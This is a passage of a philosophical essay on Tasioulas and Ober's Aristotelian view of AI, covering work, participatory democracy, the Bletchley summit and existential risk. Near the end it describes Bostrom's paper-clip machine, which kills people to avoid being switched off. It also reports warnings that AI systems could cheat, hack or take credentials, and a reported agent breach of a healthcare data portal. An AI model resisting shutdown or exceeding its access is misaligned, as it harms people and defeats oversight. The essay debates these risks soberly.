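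Aristotle believed that some people were natural slaves, yet he admitted that observers couldn't tell them from anyone else. Enslaved people used language, felt pain and carried out complicated plans. Ober and Tasioulas conclude that Aristotle believed in natural slaves because his ideal community needed them.

They infer that because AGI would have human-like reason, it would be wrong to use it as a tool, even if its owners could control it completely. Since the industry wants AGI as a tool, they conclude that nobody should try to build it.

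Whether this follows depends on what AGI means. Ober and Tasioulas think AGI must be able to ask which goals are worth pursuing. A company might build a system that could do almost any office job but couldn't do this. On their account, using it wouldn't be slavery, so their argument rules out fewer machines than it first appears to.

It is difficult to tell the two kinds of machine apart. Aristotle had a motive to see slaves as tools, and a company that profits from a machine has a similar motive. The slogan that AI is a tool could make it easier to repeat his mistake if people apply it to every new system without checking. Ober and Tasioulas don't expect to face this problem soon, though they became more careful about saying so. In May 2024 they wrote in *Why AI Needs Aristotle* that no AI system that "might be developed in the foreseeable future" would share human nature. In June they wrote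 only that none was likely to.

A builder could also reply that a machine designed to enjoy serving people would lose nothing by serving them. Aristotle similarly thought that slaves shared their masters' interests. He was wrong about human beings, but the claim might be true of an artificial being. Ober and Tasioulas admit that nobody knows what would be good for such a being, so their argument gives a strong reason for caution but doesn't establish that the machine would be wronged.

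Other philosophers have asked whether a machine could have Aristotelian virtues of its own. In *Virtue in the Machine*, published in the Greek philosophy journal *Conatus*, Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati (2025) think that the virtues can guide the design of low-risk systems but not of high-risk ones. Their main example is border control, where prudence may favour closing a border while compassion favours letting asylum seekers in. They argue that Aristotle's practical wisdom offers no clear way to decide. A machine can't deliberate about its own goals, so its designers have to set the priorities in advance, using some other moral theory. Gounaris and colleagues would still use the virtues to evaluate how such a system behaves and how people use it.

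They cite Tasioulas's 2019 paper rather than the white paper, and part of their criticism doesn't apply to the white paper. Ober and Tasioulas also deny that machines can have virtues, and they quote a remark that a bomb-disposal robot has no courage because it doesn't fear death.

But officials who run a border also face the conflict between prudence and compassion. According to the white paper, several ways of balancing such values may be acceptable, and political communities should choose among them. Asylum seekers have no vote in that choice. Ober and Tasioulas can protect them by treating human rights as a limit on what citizens may decide, but then the protection comes from rights and not from the virtues.

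### Work, basic income and games

Aristotle thought that working for others was bad for a person's character, but Tasioulas believes it can be one of the main ways to flourish. He explains why in his essay "Work and Play in the Shadow of AI", part of which Big Think published as *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS* (2024). He suggests that the core value of work is achievement, which means using human powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. An achievement is more valuable if the challenge is harder or the end more worthwhile.

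Other goods depend on achievement. People who work together towards a worthwhile goal can develop what Aristotle called civic friendship, in which they care about one another's good as well as their own advantage. They also gain self-esteem, which helps citizens relate to each other as equals.

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have both favoured a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a response to automation. The payment can't provide a difficult task that matters, or colleagues to share it with, so it would solve the problem only if people worked just for money. Ober and Tasioulas also doubt the scheme would last. They fear democratic habits would decay as large numbers of people lost their skills and status.

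They also question whether automation would pay for a basic income, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add only about 1 per cent to economic output over ten years. But the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement in July 2026 warning that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. If it does, a basic income may become affordable, and the case against relying on it will rest on the goods that money can't replace.

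Tasioulas would let robots take over some jobs, such as bomb disposal and refuse collection, even though both can involve achievement. But he distrusts academics who assume that jobs requiring no degree offer little scope for achievement. He thinks the real problem with such jobs is often low pay and bad conditions.

People can also achieve things without a job. Someone who brings up children or runs a food bank meets challenges for a worthwhile end, and a basic income would give more people time to do so. The argument therefore shows that people need worthwhile activity, but not that they need jobs. Tasioulas could reply that paid work gets millions of strangers to cooperate, and that no other institution does this on the same scale.

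The philosopher John Danaher is more hopeful about a world without work. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that people needn't despair about losing the meaning they find in their jobs, and defends a "ludic life" of play. Elsewhere, Danaher draws on Thomas Hurka, who thinks that games are a source of achievement. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but accepts rules that make the task difficult. For Hurka, the value comes from overcoming the difficulty, so it doesn't matter that getting a ball into a hole is worthless in itself.

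Tasioulas's first objection is that play is a basic good in its own right. Factory workers who kick a football around at lunchtime, for example, are mainly having fun. Hurka explains the value of playing by the value of achievement, but Tasioulas thinks achievement in a game is valuable because play is. His second objection is that the value of an achievement depends partly on its end. Most people couldn't replace the achievement of restoring people's health as a nurse by becoming good at table tennis. This would also explain why some people find no fulfilment in demanding, well-paid office jobs that serve no purpose, which the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs".

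The philosopher David Chalmers holds that life in virtual reality can be as meaningful as life outside it, which would greatly widen the range of possible games. Ober and Tasioulas, drawing on the philosopher David Wiggins, reply that through work people come to understand a world that exists independently of them and often resists their efforts, and that they can't gain this understanding from a world other people have designed.

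Tasioulas's emphasis on ends creates a problem that Hurka avoids. Chess players still enjoy winning even though computers play better, because nobody depends on the outcome of the game. But patients need to recover, and if a machine could have cured them just as well, a nurse may wonder what the human effort added. Tasioulas recognizes this problem. He writes that if governments restricted AI to keep people in work, those people might feel that their jobs were as pointless as the unnecessary ones the Soviet state created.

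A rule against replacing workers can therefore save jobs without preserving achievement. It is most likely to do both where people partly value the human presence itself, as they may with a teacher, a carer or a judge. Ober and Tasioulas would also give employees a say in how their workplace uses AI, as German workers already have a say on company supervisory boards.

### Self-rule on the Athenian model

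Governing a country is also difficult and worthwhile, and Ober and Tasioulas want many more people to take part in it. They adopt Aristotle's idea that citizens take turns ruling and being ruled. By that standard, they say, most people in today's democracies aren't truly citizens, because they do little more than vote every few years. They propose participatory democracy, in which citizens not only elect representatives but also deliberate and make decisions themselves.

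They think this would produce better decisions. Aristotle compared a large group to a pot-luck dinner, which can be better than a meal from a single host because the guests bring different things. They also think self-government is valuable in itself, because it respects citizens as people who can reason about their common affairs.

Their model is Athens, which had about 30,000 citizens in Aristotle's time, all of them adult men. Each year a lottery filled the Council of 500 with men over 30 from all 139 demes, the towns, villages and neighbourhoods of the territory. Nobody could serve more than twice, so a large proportion of citizens had a turn.

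The Council set the agenda for an Assembly that met 40 times a year, with 6,000 to 8,000 citizens at each meeting. Any citizen could ask to speak, and the crowd shouted down speakers who seemed not to know the subject. The Assembly usually voted by a show of hands. The demes dealt with local matters themselves.

At least a fifth of all citizens therefore attended each meeting. In a country with 50 million voters, the same share would be 10 million people. Ober and Tasioulas think AI could make participation possible on that scale. It would sort issues by whom they affect most, so that those people could decide them locally or in other small groups. For larger issues, it would help select a random sample of citizens to form a council. Briefed by experts, the council would set the agenda and make recommendations.

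Every affected citizen could then join a mass assembly. AI would give them all the same information, but in the language and format that suited each person. It would also circulate rival proposals and measure how many people supported each one, and how strongly, until one was ready for a vote.

Some of this hardly requires AI. The Athenians used a lottery, and Landemore (2023) cites an OECD count of nearly 600 cases in which a random sample of citizens studied an issue and made recommendations.

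Other parts would give great power to whoever controls the AI. If a city wants a new airport, someone has to decide whether it mainly affects the people under the flight path, the passengers or the whole country, and that decision is already political. Tailored information is a greater risk. Athenians in the Assembly heard the same speeches and could see how their neighbours reacted. If every citizen reads a different version, a slight change of emphasis could sway one group without anyone else noticing.

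Ober and Tasioulas want responsible people to monitor the system. They acknowledge that an elite could monopolise it, or that the AI could end up making important decisions itself, but they don't explain who would choose the monitors. Organisers could reduce the risk by publishing every version and letting each side of a debate check it.

Even an honest operator would have to deal with the values built into the models. Landemore reports that *The Economist* compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with responses to the World Values Survey, which covered 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models appeared more secular or individualist than any society.

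Experiments offer some support for the plan. For *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to mediate between people who disagreed about political questions. Members of small groups wrote their opinions, and the model drafted a statement the group might accept. The members criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

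Landemore describes a forum on bullying in virtual reality that Meta ran in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed the issue in small online groups.

DeepMind's results suggest that AI can help people find a proposal that many of them accept, and Meta's forum shows that thousands of people can deliberate online. Neither project tested tailored briefings or gave participants the power to make law. An assembly with that power would also attract people who wanted to manipulate it.

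Participants also need to understand the subject. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* quotes results from a consultation whose organisers had explained too little about its purpose and the limits of language models. One resulting statement was "AI should be more convenient".

### Democratising AI companies

Tasioulas and Landemore have argued that AI companies need democratic control. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. *We need to democratize AI* suggested that the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy. Four people had made a decision with consequences for everyone, and had explained it only by saying that Altman hadn't been candid enough. Tasioulas and Landemore argued that decision-makers at such companies should have to give reasons to their employees and the public, and that citizens'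 assemblies should hold the companies to account.

The board also lacked power. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and a better explanation might not have stopped them. The blog post *There's a model for democratizing AI* argues more generally that consulting the public isn't democratic if OpenAI and its competitors still set the agenda and make the important decisions. People also need organised groups strong enough to oppose the companies.

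Landemore now proposes using the companies' own systems, because she thinks no other method is fast enough. AI models would ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do, then draft a statement of principles within months. Citizens would correct the draft in live online discussions, and national assemblies and finally a global one could later amend or replace it. The result wouldn't be legally binding, but she hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. She suggests having several models debate each other so that people could check the record of their disagreements. She concedes, however, that a few companies would still control all the models.

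So far, the companies have asked for the public's views without giving up control. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and used them to train a model. Landemore reports that this model's answers were less biased than the standard model's in some areas. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and the model itself.

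OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. She wants governments to fund the later assemblies and commit to acting on the results, and she wants the United Nations to convene the global one, so that the companies don't end up owning the process.

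## The Bletchley summit and the dispute over existential risk

After the first AI Safety Summit, Tasioulas and Landemore also asked who gets to decide about AI. The British government held the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where delegates from more than two dozen governments met the heads of the leading AI companies. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, emphasised existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, according to City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*.

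Tasioulas, Landemore and the Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt responded in The Conversation on 7 November. They welcomed the summit but had doubts about its theme. They thought existential risk from AI was getting too much attention compared with climate change, nuclear war and other harms from AI, such as discrimination, unemployment and disinformation. They also feared that a summit on "safety" would treat regulation as a set of technical problems for experts to solve.

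### Safety as the aim of regulation

Ober and Tasioulas developed these doubts into a general criticism in their 2024 white paper. They argue that a regulator who looks only at safety in the ordinary sense, meaning protection from death and physical injury, will miss less tangible harms, such as the loss of privacy or of dignified working conditions. Such a regulator will also overlook a system's benefits, and nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing those.

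In their other criticism, Ober and Tasioulas deny that any class of experts has special authority over value judgements. They want an informed public to make these judgements. Engineers can estimate how often a medical system will miss a tumour, for example, but deciding how many missed tumours are acceptable in return for faster treatment is a value judgement.

The criticism works against a government that makes safety its whole policy on AI, but it is less convincing against a summit or an agency that specialises in safety. Aviation authorities concentrate on preventing crashes, although people fly for many reasons, and other bodies deal with noise and fares. Extinction would also end every other human good, so someone who believes in many values can still give priority to preventing it.

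The summit partly met the criticism. The Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China signed, begins with AI's potential to enhance "human wellbeing, peace and prosperity", as quoted in The Independent (2023), then mentions human rights, fairness and privacy. Tasioulas and his co-authors admitted that their worries had been "somewhat misplaced", but complained that the list was disorderly, since privacy is already a human right and fairness is already part of ethics. Somebody would still have to decide which value comes first when two conflict.

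They approved of the new UK AI Safety Institute, which would test the most advanced models, and of the companies' agreement to submit their models for scrutiny. They thought the summit's biggest achievement was perhaps including China. Ober and Tasioulas later suggested that the word "safety" had helped with this, because nobody could seriously oppose safety. But ordinary people had little part in the summit, whereas Sunak interviewed Elon Musk for nearly an hour.

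The question of what AI is for has remained open since the summit. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that, as companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Tasioulas told Ilias Karagiannis, in *Greek Australian philosopher John Tasioulas on Artificial Intelligence and ethics*, that tech companies often divert attention from what AI does now to "highly speculative scenarios of existential risk". He added that journalists too often give in to the temptation of stories about a "robot apocalypse".

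Many critics share this view. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) treats it as one of three common objections and calls it the Distraction Argument. In *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) explain the distraction using the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If fear of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, uses up too much of that pool, people will worry too little about climate change.

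Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

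A survey can't show what happens to ministers' time or research budgets, which are limited. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in *AI going rogue?* that speculation about rogue AI gets in the way of regulating present harms. But the record since 2023 gives their view little support. In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI. The EU still adopted its AI Act the next year, and most of the act concerns present uses such as hiring, credit and policing.

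The summits that followed Bletchley also focused less on the risk of extinction. Ober and Tasioulas note that the organisers of the next one, in Seoul in May 2024, dropped "safety" from its title. They add that the interim scientific report published beforehand emphasised bias, privacy and economic disruption more than existential risk. That month, twenty-five leading AI scientists complained that governments had done too little about AI's dangers since Bletchley, according to Oxford University (2024).

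Even if talk of existential risk did distract people, the risk could still be real. The argument is about how to divide attention, and that should depend partly on how large the risk is.

### What Tasioulas says about the risk

Tasioulas has been sceptical about existential risk without ruling it out. In his 2022 essay, he wrote that there was "serious doubt" about AGI emerging in any realistically foreseeable time. In *Time is running out*, published in The Sunday Times in May 2023, he and Shadbolt told readers not to "fall prey to the doom-mongers", but also to take the fears of AI experts seriously. After Bletchley, he and his co-authors said they did not dismiss the possibility of "AI running amok".

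Tasioulas's fullest statement on existential risk is in the white paper he wrote with Ober. They write that the worry "cannot be dismissed" but is "seriously over-hyped" relative to more concrete and imminent problems, such as injustice and damage to democracy and work. They also think it would be foolhardy to say in advance what AI will never be able to do.

They are mainly sceptical that machines will destroy humanity without anyone intending it. They call the use of AI by terrorists or authoritarian governments a serious threat and discuss it as a form of existential risk. A group that used AI to design a pandemic could kill as many people as a machine that escaped control. So Tasioulas already accepts one kind of existential risk from AI.

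He has since written more about how the pursuit of AGI affects people's idea of themselves. In *Why AI Is A Threat*, a talk he gave in Athens, Tasioulas (2025) warns that companies will be tempted to announce AGI early by lowering their estimate of what human beings can do. In *The classical key to the AI revolution*, Tasioulas (2025) argues that talk of AGI weakens the humanistic outlook that democracy needs by hiding profound differences between humans and machines.

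### Contestable forecasts

Ober and Tasioulas say that the fear of runaway AI depends on contestable assumptions about how the technology will develop and how fast. The *Sunday Times* article says that readers might discount the experts' forecasts because experts are as prone to doom-mongering as anyone else and tend to exaggerate the importance of their own field. Experts also disagree with each other, as some expected AGI very soon, while others recalled the failed predictions about self-driving cars and thought it would take decades.

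A commentary published by the defence think tank RUSI replies that the scientists who warn of extinction are neither outsiders nor doom-mongers. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, and Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited computer scientist. The heads of the leading companies have also acknowledged the risk. Researchers' motives don't settle the matter, since a researcher may exaggerate AI's power out of vanity or play down its dangers to protect a career.

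Disagreement about when AGI will arrive is also a poor reason for delaying preparations. If it might take either five years or fifty, a government has to be ready for five. Tasioulas and Shadbolt begin their article with a survey in which half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction at 10 per cent. Even if those researchers exaggerate the risk tenfold, 1 per cent is far more than anyone would accept from a power station.

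Tasioulas could object that such percentages are guesses and shouldn't dictate policy. That is a fair objection to precise calculations, but governments try to prevent nuclear war without an agreed estimate of how likely it is. Tasioulas and Shadbolt use nuclear arms control as their model for AI, and want the great powers to agree on minimal standards, which they describe as "giving up on the best to avoid the very worst".

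### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Much of the debate goes back to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than any other to change concern about AI from "silly" to "serious", in the words of Quillette (2024). In the thought experiment, someone tells a very capable machine to make as many paper clips as possible. The machine calculates that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, and that their bodies contain useful atoms. It kills everyone, without malice, because that is the most efficient way to follow its instruction.

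Ober and Tasioulas doubt that a true AGI would be so "morally obtuse". They draw on Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom. Cleverness is skill in finding the means to a goal, whatever the goal, so a swindler can be clever. Practical wisdom includes cleverness but also the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing and which means are acceptable. They object that Russell and others reduce intelligence to cleverness. They argue that a machine with the whole range of human abilities would also have practical wisdom, and would recognise that making paper clips doesn't justify mass killing.

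Bostrom's reply, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, which is close to what Aristotle called cleverness. So Bostrom can agree that the paper-clip machine lacks practical wisdom. If Tasioulas reserves the name "true AGI" for machines that have practical wisdom, the paper-clip machine would not count as one, but it would be just as dangerous.

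Tasioulas therefore needs the stronger claim that a machine couldn't become clever enough to defeat humanity without also becoming wise. Human beings are poor evidence for this. Ober and Tasioulas remark that, on the narrow definition of intelligence, a serial killer can be flawlessly intelligent. On their own definition, the killer reasons badly about what to do but is just as dangerous.

Ober and Tasioulas's account of morality raises a further difficulty. They hold that human morality depends on human nature, and that a being with a different nature would have a different morality. Their example is the Greek gods, whose conduct is often monstrous by human standards. If they are right, an AGI could be perfectly wise by the standards that suit its own nature and still treat people as badly as Zeus did, so Ober and Tasioulas can't rely on its wisdom to protect humanity.

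### Common sense and control in 2026

In his Athens talk, Tasioulas said that common sense had proved very hard to achieve in AI. He cited systems that mistake a cat for a skateboard, which no human would do. But his example of a language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and later models make far fewer elementary mistakes.

A machine's lack of common sense is little reassurance that it is safe. Tasioulas told Karagiannis that one reason to restrict autonomous weapons is that they can make "egregious errors that no human would ever make". A machine without common sense is also more likely to take an instruction to make paper clips too literally.

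Tasioulas also said in Athens that an AI system can't choose its goals and only optimises for the goal programmed into it. That description fits Bostrom's machine exactly, but it fits modern language models less well, because their developers train them on examples and feedback and can't be sure what tendencies they will acquire. Shao (2026), in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*, quotes Shadbolt's warning that capable systems could cheat, hack into other systems or obtain credentials in ways their developers hadn't foreseen. Shao also mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly breached a data portal linked to Australia's public healthcare system in June 2026.

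A breach of that kind is a concrete harm that falls far short of extinction, which fits Tasioulas's view of what is most imminent. But it does not support the idea that better machines will be safer because they are wiser. If the risk of catastrophe is low only because today's models can't do enough damage, it will rise as they improve, unless safeguards improve too.

Shadbolt's position has hardly changed since 2023. He told Shao that he wasn't primarily focused on existential risk from hypothetical superintelligence. But he listed loss of control among his three main concerns, and said researchers should keep studying recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable versions of themselves.

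### Future people and present people

Ober and Tasioulas also object to the ethics behind the concern. They say people who warn of existential risk often rely on utilitarianism, which Tasioulas rejects because it would sacrifice individuals to increase total welfare. Some are also longtermists, who give people in the distant future the same weight as people alive now. The philosopher William MacAskill defends that view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

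If we combine the two, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can count for more than saving a million people today for certain. Suppose that 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 million lives on average. Tasioulas has good reason to resist this reasoning, because it would let a small and uncertain reduction in risk outweigh the rights of people who need help now.

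But the case for preventing extinction can rest on people alive today. There are about eight billion of them, so a 1 per cent chance of killing them all amounts to 80 million deaths on average. The case also doesn't depend on utilitarianism, because on Tasioulas's own theory everyone's interest in staying alive is important enough to give others duties, and these plausibly include a duty not to gamble with people's lives for profit. He and Shadbolt came close to saying so in 2023, when they wrote that companies racing for market dominance were turning the public into "guinea pigs" for untested systems. If a company risked everyone's life without asking them, that would also conflict with his belief in democratic control.

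### Alignment and slavery

Ober and Tasioulas's last objection is that preventing the danger could itself be morally wrong. They think using an AGI as a tool would be like slavery, so they consider it "deeply morally ill-judged" to speak of controlling one or aligning it with human purposes.

This is an argument against building an AGI, but it would not reduce the risk if one were built. Slavery is wrong, but that has never made enslaved people less likely to revolt. If people had no right to restrain an AGI, they would also lose one of their protections against it.

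The charge applies more clearly to control than to alignment. Control restrains a being from doing what it wants, whereas alignment tries to shape what it wants. Parents do something similar when they raise a child to be kind, and nobody calls that slavery. Raising a child to want only its parents' convenience would be different, and an AI company may intend something like that. Neither control nor alignment wrongs a machine that doesn't matter morally in its own right, and Ober and Tasioulas think no existing system matters in that way.

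Some of the people most afraid of extinction agree with Ober and Tasioulas that nobody should try to create AGI. The essay Keep The Future Human argues for stopping short of superintelligence and says that "Tool AI" could provide almost everything humanity wants from the technology. Ober and Tasioulas also want AI to remain an intelligent tool, though mainly to promote human flourishing.

A country that gave up AGI would need to know that its rivals had done the same. Tasioulas told Karagiannis that this would be much harder to verify for AI than for nuclear technology. He took hope from John F. Kennedy, who negotiated a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union in the middle of the Cold War. But fear of nuclear war helped bring both governments to that agreement. If Tasioulas persuades governments that the existential risk from AI is over-hyped, they will have less reason to agree to the restraint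 he wants.
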